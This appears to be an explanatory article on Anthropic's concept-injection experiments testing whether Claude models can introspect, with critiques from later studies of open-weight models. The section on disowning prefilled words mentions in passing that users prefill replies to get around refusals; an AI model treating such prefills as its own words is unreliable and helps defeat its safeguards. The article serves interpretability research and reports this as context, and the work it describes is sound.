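# Anthropic's Concept-Injection Test of Introspection in Claude

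## What the study asked and how a concept is injected

Introspection ordinarily means observing one's own mental states and reporting on them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often write as if they can do this, describing what they were thinking, how they reached an answer and how sure they are of it. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether such descriptions ever draw on what is happening inside the model. He studied Claude models made by his employer, the AI company Anthropic. His technique, which he calls concept injection, adds the internal pattern for a known concept, such as bread, to a model's computations while it runs. He then asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

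### Why conversation cannot settle the question

Simply asking a model about its inner states is a weak test of whether it introspects. Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* quotes Claude 4 answering a question about its own consciousness with "I find myself genuinely uncertain about this". Taken alone, that answer is almost worthless as evidence. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, in which people constantly describe their inner lives, so a model can describe itself fluently whether or not anything inside it matches the words. A plausible self-description that is not based on the state it claims to describe is called a confabulation.

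Confabulation is sometimes easy to spot. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included brainstorming, picturing the savanna, and a last step in which Gemini "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Without that step, the account would have sounded plausible, and a reader couldn't have told whether it was true.

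Some earlier studies got round this by checking self-reports against behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o to predict how Llama would respond to hypothetical prompts. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate, although GPT-4o was the stronger model and had trained on the same kind of examples of Llama's behaviour. Betley and colleagues, whose work Lindsey reviews, trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking.

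Researchers had already steered models by adding vectors to their activations, and had also asked models about themselves. Lindsey's new step was to manipulate the same state that he asked the model to report. He therefore knew what a true report would have to contain, and he could check whether the report changed when the state did.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. (Gemma 3 27B, a Google model on which a later study repeated the test, has 62 layers.) Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text, including those in the residual stream.

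Layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, so a computation at one word can affect the processing of words much later in the text. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The model's middle and late layers tend to hold information that is more abstract than the words it reads or writes. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations, so pushing the residual stream in the "bread" direction makes the model more likely to talk about bread.

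### Four criteria, and two other definitions

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective awareness only if the description meets four criteria.

The simplest criterion is that the model's description of itself must be accurate. Models fail it when they claim knowledge they lack or misdescribe the internal steps they use to do a calculation.

Grounding requires a model's description of its internal state to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may only be repeating a phrase it learned in training, which it would write whatever its internal state.

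Internality requires the causal path to run inside the model, not through text it has already written. Suppose researchers steer a model so strongly towards one topic that it keeps bringing it up. After a few sentences, the model may remark on this repetition. The remark is accurate, and the steering caused it, but anyone reading the transcript could have made it.

The criterion of metacognitive representation is harder to state than the others and much harder to test. Lindsey requires the model to represent internally the fact that it is having a particular thought, and requires its report to come from that representation. For example, researchers could ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it choose "love" as the next word. The resulting sentence is accurate,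 grounded and arguably internal, but it fails this criterion because the model registered nothing about its own state before saying "love".

Lindsey acknowledges that he does not demonstrate such representations directly. His evidence depends on how he words the question. An impulse to say "love" is enough to answer "What are you thinking about?", but it does not directly help the model answer "Do you detect an injected thought?", where the reply has to begin with something like "yes" or "I notice". If the model replies this way when a concept is injected and denies detecting anything when none is, some intermediate step must have converted the concept's presence into a judgement about it. This inference seems reasonable but has two weak points. The judgement might be only that "something here is unusual", as Lindsey grants. The inference also assumes that the injected vector has no cruder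 way of producing a "yes", which later critics have challenged.

Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, on which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. These conditions roughly match Lindsey's accuracy and grounding criteria. Comșa and Shanahan count as introspection a case where Gemini judges its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from how its own text reads. Lindsey's internality criterion excludes this case.

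Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes, and he reports that he has a fever. His bodily state caused his accurate report by way of the thermometer, but this is hardly introspection. Their own definition requires a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They also reran the sampling temperature task on four GPT and Gemini models. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models almost always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'.

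Lindsey finds this definition more compelling than the lightweight one and compares its requirement of privileged access to his internality criterion. The match is not perfect, because although a reader of the transcript cannot know about an injection before the model mentions it, a third party with access to the activations might detect one with little computation. It is unclear what Song and colleagues' definition implies in that case. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel have since proposed stricter conditions.

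### Making a concept vector and adding it

For his main experiments Lindsey took 50 randomly selected words, among them dust, trumpets, secrecy, aquariums and bread. He gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the model's reply. He did the same with 100 other words (desks, laughter, galaxies and so on) and averaged those recordings. The concept vector is the difference:

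v = a(bread) − average of a(word) over the 100 baseline words

where a stands for the recorded activations. The subtraction is needed because most of what the model holds at that point has little to do with bread. A user has made a request, the request has a certain form, and a reply is due. All of that is in the baseline recordings too, so it largely cancels, and what remains is whatever sets bread apart from the average word.

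To inject the concept, Lindsey multiplies the vector by a number, the injection strength, and adds the result to the residual stream at one chosen layer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, who repeated the test on two large open-weight models (models whose parameters are public), write the operation as a formula. Without its subscripts it reads:

h′ = h + αv

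Here h is the residual stream as the model computed it, α is the injection strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives.

In a toy model whose residual stream has only three numbers, the recording for bread might be (4, 1, 3) and the average over the baseline words (3, 1, 1). Subtracting the average from the recording gives the concept vector, (1, 0, 2). Its middle number is 0 because bread does not differ from the baseline average there. If the model is then reading unrelated text and its residual stream at the chosen layer is (5, −2, 0), an injection at strength 2 adds (2, 0, 4), so the next layer receives (7, −2, 4).

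The later layers receive only the sum, (7, −2, 4), with nothing to mark which part was injected and no copy of the original (5, −2, 0) to compare it with. To detect the injection, the model would have to rely on (7, −2, 4) being unusual in this context. Lindsey guesses that the mechanism is some form of anomaly detection.

He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and a range of layers, injecting each vector at the layer he had recorded it from. If the strength is too low, the model typically reports nothing. If it is too high, the concept dominates the answer or the text becomes garbled.

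It is not entirely clear what such a vector represents. Lindsey checked that a strong enough injection makes the model's responses reflect the word, but he acknowledges that the vectors may carry other meanings too. He also made his recordings when the model was about to talk about the word, so a "bread" vector may partly be a readiness to say "bread". It is therefore not very surprising when a model under injection names the right concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of open-weight models, makes this point. It separates identification (naming the right concept) from detection (reporting that there is an injected thought at all) and concentrates on detection.

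### The detection test

In the opening message, the experimenter tells the model that he is an interpretability researcher with access to its internals. He says he can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model's reply, "Ok.", is scripted. The experimenter then announces the first trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

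Injection starts at the line break just before the words "Trial 1" and continues on every later token, including those in the model's own answer. The model therefore processes the explanation without injection and the question with it. The vector is still steering the model towards the concept as it writes its reply, so the order of events within the reply is very important.

Control trials use the same script with nothing injected. Without them, a model that always answered "yes" would seem to detect every injection. In 100 control trials, none of the production models (the versions of Claude that Anthropic has released) reported a detection.

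For each combination of model, layer and strength, Lindsey ran 50 trials and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the answers. To count as a success, an answer must be coherent, claim a detection and name the injected concept or something close to it. The claim must also come before the answer mentions the concept. Lindsey (2026), a reissue of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes an answer that breaks this last rule. With "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state "feels like my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought. The model could have inferred the injection from its own sentence, so the trial counts as a failure.

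The grading instructions are slightly looser than this suggests. They allow the claim to come "along with" the concept, and they accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the word. That answer is uncomfortably close to the "love" case, which the metacognitive criterion is meant to exclude. Answers that open with a plain statement of detection are better evidence.

### The all-caps example

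In Lindsey's leading example, the vector came from a contrasting pair of prompts rather than the "Tell me about" procedure. He recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt containing text in capital letters and on a control prompt, then subtracted one from the other. He injected the resulting vector about two thirds of the way up the model's layers and ran the detection test. Without the injection, Opus 4.1 said it detected no injected thought. With it, the reply began "I notice what appears to be an injected thought" and connected the thought with loudness or shouting.

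The opening words are the most important evidence, because when the model wrote "I notice", its output contained nothing about capitals or volume from which it could have inferred the injection. The information must have travelled through the activations, as internality requires. The change from the uninjected reply is evidence of grounding, and "shouting" is a fair description of the concept Lindsey injected.

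Opus 4.1 also described the thought as "overly intense" and wrote that it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that the model may have confabulated these details, probably under the influence of the prompt, and that his experiment verifies only the detection and the basic identification. He also chose the prompts and strengths for this example and its companions by hand, so they show what a success looks like but not how often one occurs.

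### What Lindsey claims, and what he says about consciousness

He concludes that current models have some "functional" introspective awareness, meaning that they can sometimes answer questions about their internal states correctly, and that those states cause the answers. The ability fails on most trials, and its mechanisms could be shallow and narrowly specialised. Concept injection also creates a situation that never occurs in training or ordinary use, so it is unclear how far the results apply to normal conversation.

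Lindsey advises against strong inferences about consciousness, partly because the answer depends heavily on which theory one holds. Higher-order theories treat representations of one's own mental states as necessary for consciousness, so the metacognitive criterion would matter greatly to someone who accepts such a theory. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a biological substrate could regard the experiment as irrelevant. Under other theories, such as integrated information theory, the answer may depend on the underlying mechanism, which his experiments do not determine.

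He also uses philosophers' distinction between access consciousness (information being available for reasoning, report and deliberate decisions) and phenomenal consciousness (raw subjective experience). He writes that his results could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness, but that they provide no direct evidence about phenomenal consciousness.

Anthropic has since become less tentative about access consciousness. Its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word, that Claude can report, call up on request and use in reasoning. In one experiment, which repeats the injection test, the researchers injected the pattern for "lightning", and Claude reported that the thought was about lightning. The company concludes that these findings show "something substantial" about access consciousness in language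 models. Its position on experience has barely changed. Its experiments do not show that Claude feels anything, and it doubts that any scientific experiment could settle the matter.

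## What the four experiments found in Claude

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time on the detection test when Lindsey injected concepts about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and the other Claude models did worse.

The 20% success rate is the highest Lindsey found across combinations of strength and layer, each tested in 50 trials, and the best result of such a search is usually a little higher than the true rate. Even ignoring this selection effect, 10 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Luck can't account for the whole figure, though, because Opus 4.1 never claimed a detection in its control trials and a success also requires naming the right word. When Lindsey reran the test with a slightly reworded question, the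 success rate was 18% over 50 trials.

Zero false positives in 100 control trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model that falsely reported an injected thought 3% of the time would still produce no false positives in 100 trials about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05). Even a 3% rate is far below the 20% success rate. If anything, the comparison understates the model's performance, since any claim of detection in a control trial counts as a false positive, while a success also requires identifying the right concept.

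### How the failures look

At low strengths the model usually denied detecting anything. The faintness of the injected concept may explain some of these denials, but not all, because some concepts went unnoticed at strengths that were enough for others. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injected thought even though the concept appeared in its reply. When Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, it once issued such a denial and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." He counts such replies as clear failures, but allows that the model may have detected something and that another tendency, such as an impulse to refuse, masked it.

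High strengths produced what the paper calls "brain damage". With "dust" injected, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. With "vegetables", it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", apparently losing track of its identity. The useful range of strengths differs from concept to concept, so using a single strength for all 50 words probably misses some detections.

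The success rate also depended heavily on the layer where the concept was injected. In Opus 4.1 it peaks fairly sharply at the layer two thirds of the way through the model. Most other models also peak in their second half, though not always as sharply. When Lindsey injected a concept later than the peak, Opus 4.1 sometimes talked about the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one too late, as in the "amphitheaters" reply. Because he recorded and injected each vector at the same layer, he can't tell whether the best layer is where the model represents concepts most clearly or where it is best able to notice them.

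### Which vectors Opus 4.1 noticed

To compare kinds of concept, Lindsey made 50 vectors for each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. He injected them at the best layer and at strength 2. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", and had at least some success in every category. The ranking is hard to interpret because the strength multiplies whatever vector the recording procedure yields, and these vectors may differ in length. Some categories may therefore have received a stronger injection than others.

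He also injected random vectors, which represent no particular concept. Opus 4.1 detected none of these until he made them as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported a detection in only 9 of 100 trials. These 9 count detection alone, since a random vector has no concept to identify. The 20% for concept vectors counts only trials in which the model also identified the concept, so the real gap between the two kinds of vector is wider than the figures suggest. The model evidently doesn't respond to a vector's size alone.

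The results for reversed concept vectors complicate this. Lindsey flipped the sign of every number in a vector, which pushes the model away from "bread", say, instead of towards it. Reversed vectors have no obvious meaning, yet at strength 4 Opus 4.1 detected them about as well as ordinary ones. When asked what the thought was about, it named things like "mirror", "water", "home" and "Pennsylvania" for both random and reversed vectors, with no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that it confabulated these answers, which would mean that Opus 4.1 can notice a change without knowing what changed.

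### Asking without the explanation

In the main test, the experimenter tells the model about injected thoughts before asking about them. Lindsey also asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without this explanation, using Opus 4.1's best layer and an injection strength of 2. The model answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and in 42% of 50 trials with one. But only 2 of those 50 replies suggested introspection. One, with "amphitheaters" injected, described architectural spaces layered within the model's processing. The other, with "memories" injected, mentioned "different textures of remembering".

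This result is weak because a general push towards "yes" could also increase the number of yes answers, and a reply that never mentions anything related to the concept gives no reason to think otherwise. Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the original prompt makes the model better at detecting an injection, and that the model may still have this ability to a lesser degree without the explanation. Two replies in 50 give little support to the second claim.

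He also asked two questions without the explanation: "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?" Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than other models did. These successes are weaker evidence of introspection, because an impulse to say the word is enough to produce them.

### Do more capable models introspect better?

Lindsey ran the detection test on nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. He also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants. These start from the same base models, which have only learned to predict text, but their post-training is designed to minimise refusals and puts less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. To compare the models, he subtracted each one's false-positive rate from its success rate at the layer and injection strength where it did best.

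Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, performed best. He takes this as a sign that general improvements in intelligence help introspection. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because performance did not correlate strongly with capability among the other models, and Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4, so the two are closer to one data point than to two.

Post-training also makes the results harder to interpret. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only variants did better, although each pair shares a base model. The helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 all had success rates significantly above their false-positive rates. So a low score for a production model may reflect what its post-training taught it to say about itself rather than what it can detect. Lindsey's grading adds to this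 problem because he instructed the grader to fail any reply in which the model denies having thoughts or being able to introspect.

Removing the reluctance led some helpful-only variants to claim injected thoughts at a high rate in control trials, where nothing had been injected. The helpful-only variant of Opus 4 most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant", and at other times umbrellas, carousels or the colour blue. Post-training therefore partly explains why the production models avoided such false claims.

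The base models did worst. They had fairly high false-positive rates, and none scored above zero after the subtraction. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to eliciting strong introspective awareness. He says it is unclear whether the finished assistants differ because of their post-training, the earlier training of their base models, or both. The top of the ranking makes it reasonable to guess that more capable models introspect better, but the rest of the ranking provides little support for this.

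### Telling an injected word from the text on the page

Lindsey's concept vectors come from the model's responses to text, so injecting one might just make the model "see" a word that isn't there. His second experiment tests for this confusion.

He showed the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected an unrelated concept over the sentence's tokens only. In one run he asked which word the model thought about when reading the sentence, and in a separate run he asked it to repeat the sentence. A pair of sentence and concept counted as a success only if the model got both right. The repeated sentence had to appear word for word in the reply. To score the word the model named, a grader picked the closest match from a list of ten words that included the injected one, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

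All the models did well above chance over 50 pairs, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey left out the helpful-only variants of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 because they didn't follow the response format. In Opus 4.1, the layer two thirds of the way through again worked best. At intermediate injection strengths in that layer, the model could name the concept when asked for a thought and still copy the sentence when asked for the text. So an injected concept such as "bread" doesn't have to overwrite or add to the words the model reads.

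This is weaker evidence of introspection than the detection test, because a mere inclination to say "bread" is enough to pass the naming task. Lindsey does not find the result very surprising, since middle and late layers were already known to hold abstract information separately from the raw text. He does find it notable that the model draws on either the injected concept or the text, depending on which one it is asked for. Both prompts told the model to "Answer immediately", and the Opus models did substantially worse when he removed that phrase. He treats the result as proof that the ability exists but makes no claim about how general it is.

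### Disowning a word it did not choose

The third experiment is the closest to a situation where a model might need introspection in ordinary use. Users can sometimes "prefill" a model's reply by writing the start of it themselves and letting the model continue. People do this to get around refusals, so it can be useful for a model to detect when it didn't write the words attributed to it.

Lindsey again showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. This time he wrote the model's answer himself, using a random word such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically replied that it was an accident, which is correct in that they hadn't chosen the word.

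The model could arrive at that answer in two ways. It could look back at the sentence and work out only then that "bread" was an unlikely response, or it could use its attention heads to retrieve what it had computed earlier, when it was about to answer and was preparing a different word.

To find out which route the model used, Lindsey injected the concept of bread over the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. If the model checks its earlier activations, it should find "bread" there and mistake the prefilled word for its own. Opus 4.1 did so, and in the examples he gives, it accepted the word as intentional and made up an explanation of why it had come to mind. In one case the explanation was so strained that the model then retreated from it.

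He measured the effect over 50 pairs of sentences and words by counting how often the model called the word an accident, which he calls the apology rate. Injecting the matching concept reduced apologies, and he ran several controls to narrow down why. He injected an unrelated concept in the same place, to check that not just any disturbance would have this effect. He had the model copy the sentence, to check that the injection hadn't erased it. He also injected the matching concept after the prefilled word, over the question about whether the model had meant it, and this did not produce a similar effect. The last control matters most because the later injection should have worked too if the vector had only made the model more inclined to accept "bread" when it answered.

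Opus 4 and 4.1 again showed the largest effect, and many other models showed a smaller one. But the best layer in Opus 4.1 was now slightly over halfway through the model. The layer two thirds of the way through, which was best in the first two experiments, was not effective here. Lindsey infers that models have separate mechanisms for different introspective tasks rather than a single faculty of introspection.

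The controls strongly suggest that Opus 4.1 uses its earlier activations, but they don't establish that those activations represent a prior intention. An injection over the sentence might instead change what the sentence seems to be about, making "bread" a sensible response. The copying control doesn't exclude this, since a model can reproduce a sentence exactly while misreading its meaning. Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished plan, and the middle-layer peak would fit somewhere along it.

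The model's final answer is false, because Lindsey chose the word, and its explanation is a confabulation. The experiment is still evidence that internal states influence what the model says about its own actions, but it also shows that tampering with those states can make the model's account badly wrong.

### Thinking about a word on request

In the last experiment, Lindsey asked the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a matching prompt, he told it not to think about that word. In both prompts, he told it to write only the sentence. He injected nothing and did not ask the model to report anything.

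He then compared the model's activations during the sentence with the concept vector for the word. His measure was cosine similarity, which captures how closely two vectors point in the same direction whatever their lengths:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

Here h is the residual stream, v is the concept vector, h · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the three-number toy model, the residual stream (5, −2, 0) has a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with the bread vector (1, 0, 2). Adding the bread vector at strength 2 gives (7, −2, 4) and raises the similarity to about 0.81. The real experiment added no vector, so only the instruction could raise the similarity.

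When told to think about the word, every model represented it above the baseline, which Lindsey took from the vectors of unrelated words, and more strongly than when told not to think about it. Most models still represented it above the baseline when told not to. In individual sentences, the similarity to the word's vector tended to spike at particular tokens, with no obvious pattern to which ones.

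Incentives worked almost as well as instructions on Opus 4.1, which showed a similar difference between prompts that promised a reward for thinking about the word and prompts that threatened punishment for it. Lindsey also tried promising donations to charity or to terrorist organisations. As controls, he used sentences that mention the word in a positive or negative way without asking the model to think about it, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". These produced much smaller differences or none. There was also little difference when the reward or punishment depended on whether the user thought about the word. So mentioning the word alongside "don't" or "reward" isn't enough to produce the effect.

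In this experiment, the gap between "think" and "don't think" was typically larger in earlier and less capable models, which breaks the pattern of the most capable models doing best. In Opus 4.1, the representation of the word fell back to baseline by the final layer, where the model selects its next token. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above baseline there, as though the model were about to say the word. Lindsey describes the newer models' representation as "silent".

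*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic paper, examines the same behaviour in more detail. It describes how to find, for each word, the internal pattern that on average makes a model more likely to say that word now or later. When asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the numbers, but patterns for words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" were among the strongest until the last few layers, where the pattern for the next token replaced them. In another test, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The pattern for "nine" appeared first, followed by "seven" at later layers.

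Anthropic also found that telling Claude not to think about something made the concept's pattern much stronger than never mentioning it, though weaker than asking Claude to think about it. Patterns for "damn" and "failure" often appeared along with the forbidden concept. The company suggests that Claude may be recognising its own lapse, but "damn" might also appear by association, because Claude was trained on human writing, which is full of people who try not to think of something and fail.

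Lindsey cautions that modulating a representation may not require introspective awareness as he defines it, because the model never has to describe its state. He suspects that the model uses much the same machinery as it would if told to talk about aquariums, except that it doesn't output the word.

### The limitations Lindsey states

Lindsey used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, which he lists as one of four limitations. He expects the choice of prompts to affect the results, possibly a great deal.

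Concept injection is artificial, so he suggests also studying the mechanisms behind introspective behaviour that occurs without it. It is also uncertain what his concept vectors represent in a model, and he thinks the best remedy may be a wider range of experiments with vectors obtained in different ways.

The Claude models differ from one another in many ways at once. Without models that differ only in size, or only in post-training, the experiments can't pinpoint why one model does better than another.

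## Whether a reported detection is introspection

Opus 4.1's correct reports could be explained with little or no introspection. The injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The model might sense that something was injected but not what it was, or it might sense only that something is unusual, without detecting that the change is in its own activations. Critics have tested these explanations on open-weight models, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude. Their tests can therefore show that a model could pass Lindsey's test without introspecting, but not that Claude did.

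### Does injection just push answers towards "yes"?

Lindsey anticipated the explanation critics call yes-bias, that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model did not say yes more often. The model might also claim a detection because doing so lets it talk about the concept. To rule this out, Lindsey reworded the question so that it ended "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice", which let the model talk about the concept either way. Opus 4.1 succeeded on this version 18% of the time.

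Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, objects that counting answers can hide the push. The scores that a model gives possible next tokens are called logits, and it converts them into probabilities. If d is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and other tokens are ignored, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose injection adds 3 to d whatever the question is. If d starts at −10, as it might for "Is the Earth flat?", P(yes) rises from 0.00005 to 0.0009, and 100 trials would probably not produce a single yes. If d starts at −1, P(yes) rises from 0.27 to 0.88. The same increase in d would show up in the answers only in the second case. Opus 4.1 reported no detections in 100 control trials, which puts its starting d on the detection question below about −3.5. That could still be far above its d for the underwater question.

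In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the logits in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They injected a concept over one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. They then repeated the injection with factual questions whose answer is no. At the earliest layer, the strongest injection raised d by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so introspection isn't needed to explain the shift on the detection question.

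However, d on the detection question was −3.96 before any injection, so after rising by 3.19 it was still below zero, meaning that on average the model still preferred "no". Hahami and colleagues scored the model on whether d rose, not on which answer it would have given. Llama 8B therefore barely showed the behaviour that Lindsey found in Claude, and we can learn little about Opus 4.1 by explaining Llama's shifts.

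The same model also did well on tasks where a push towards "yes" would not help. When Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences and injected a concept over one of them, it picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy against 50% by chance. Both abilities depended on injecting the concept within the first few of the model's 32 layers, and were gone when the injection came at about the middle layer or later. Opus 4.1 did best with injections two thirds of the way through its layers, so it may have been using a different ability. Hahami and colleagues call their result partial introspection, but they think the model relies on the same general machinery that it uses for ordinary text. The model could use that machinery to pick out a sentence without representing the sentence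 as containing a thought.

Sridharan ran a similar comparison on 14 open-weight models from five families, measuring how much further injection moved d on the detection question than on factual questions. The difference averaged 0.013, which is practically zero, but ranged from +4.14 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to −2.83 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Sridharan's explanation is that injection makes a model less sure of whatever it would have answered. This moves d towards zero from either side, and the most confident "no" answers move furthest.

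To test this, Sridharan reversed the questions, asking "Was this a control trial?" and "Is the Earth round?" A simple yes-bias should have pushed answers further towards "yes". In several models, including Qwen 235B and Gemma 27B, the obvious "yes" answers moved towards "no" instead, as the explanation predicts. Other models did not fit this pattern; Gemma 1B, for example, moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question.

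Loss of confidence moves d towards zero, which can raise P(yes) to 0.5 at most. Opus 4.1's 20% is below that limit. Lederman and Mahowald also found evidence against a general push towards "yes" when they repeated Lindsey's control on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 750 injections for each of 20 questions. The models still answered "no" to nearly all the questions they had answered "no" to without injection. The largest exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered "yes" 22.7% of the time.

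They also estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at intermediate layers, which partly answers the objection about hidden shifts. On questions that the models had answered "no" before injection, the injection mostly lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" or left it unchanged. In the detection test, it raised the ratio greatly, even on trials where the model denied an injection. But some of their results support Sridharan. Qwen had answered "yes" to two of the 20 questions before injection, and under injection it answered "yes" to them only 54% and 51.5% of the time, which looks very much like lost confidence.

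Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, offer a different defence of the detection test in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They tried seven versions of the prompt on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. Both models detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives, under Lindsey's original prompt, under one that offered a concept of the model's choice, and under one that understated how often injections happened and asked the model to be conservative. They also detected injections without false positives when the prompt rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept, so they don't seem to claim detections just to talk about the concept. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen, and leaving out the explanation of injections produced more false positives and fewer detections in both.

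They also tested whether the detected concepts are simply those whose vectors point towards "yes". They divided 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often, and found the direction between the two groups' average vectors. They then took vectors from the first group and replaced the part along that direction with the corresponding part of a vector from the second group. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they instead kept that part and replaced everything else, detection fell almost as far, to 44.4%, which would not have happened if detection depended only on that direction.

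Their other test used differences between concept vectors. For any two concepts A and B, the vectors A − B and B − A point in opposite directions, so they can't both point towards "yes". Yet in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of readily detected concepts, Gemma reported an injection for both vectors. This result and Opus 4.1's ability to detect reversed vectors count strongly against a fixed "yes" direction. They count less strongly against Sridharan's account, since disturbances in opposite directions could both make the model less confident in answering "no". The 66.1% detection rate is harder to explain on that account because it is above the 50% limit.

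### Noticing an injection without knowing its content

A model could detect an injection without having access to what was injected. Sridharan tested this by naming a concept in the question, for example "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?", and then injecting either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. In none of the 14 models did the matching concept raise d significantly more than the wrong one. Because the test pooled results across seven depths and five strengths, it could have missed an effect concentrated in one layer, like the one in Opus 4.1.

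Sridharan attributes correct identifications to "concept leakage", in which the vector is still active while the model writes its reply and makes the word for the concept likely to appear.

Lederman and Mahowald reach a similar conclusion about identification from a much larger experiment, which injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a detection in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies but identified the concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported a detection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

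"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. It seems to be a default for Qwen, which gives it a 97% probability when told "Name a word". Llama gives it only 0.01%, so its frequent "apple" guesses remain unexplained. Both models' wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models detect that something happened and then guess the concept.

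The grading method weakens their argument from wrong guesses. They told the grader to accept any guess in the same "semantic neighborhood" as the injected concept, so near misses did not count as wrong, and the remaining guesses were bound to look unrelated to the concept. The guesses of "apple" show that the models often fall back on a default, but they don't show that the models get no information about the concept's content.

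In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." This hint helped identification more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gain was 17.7 percentage points for identification and 11.4 for detection. The unequal gains suggest that detection and identification are partly separate. The hint also caused no false positives in control trials, so an odd word in the transcript was not enough to make the models report an injection.

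They then stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle and later layers, as expected from concept leakage. For earlier layers, stopping the injection did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so leakage while the model writes can't explain every correct answer.

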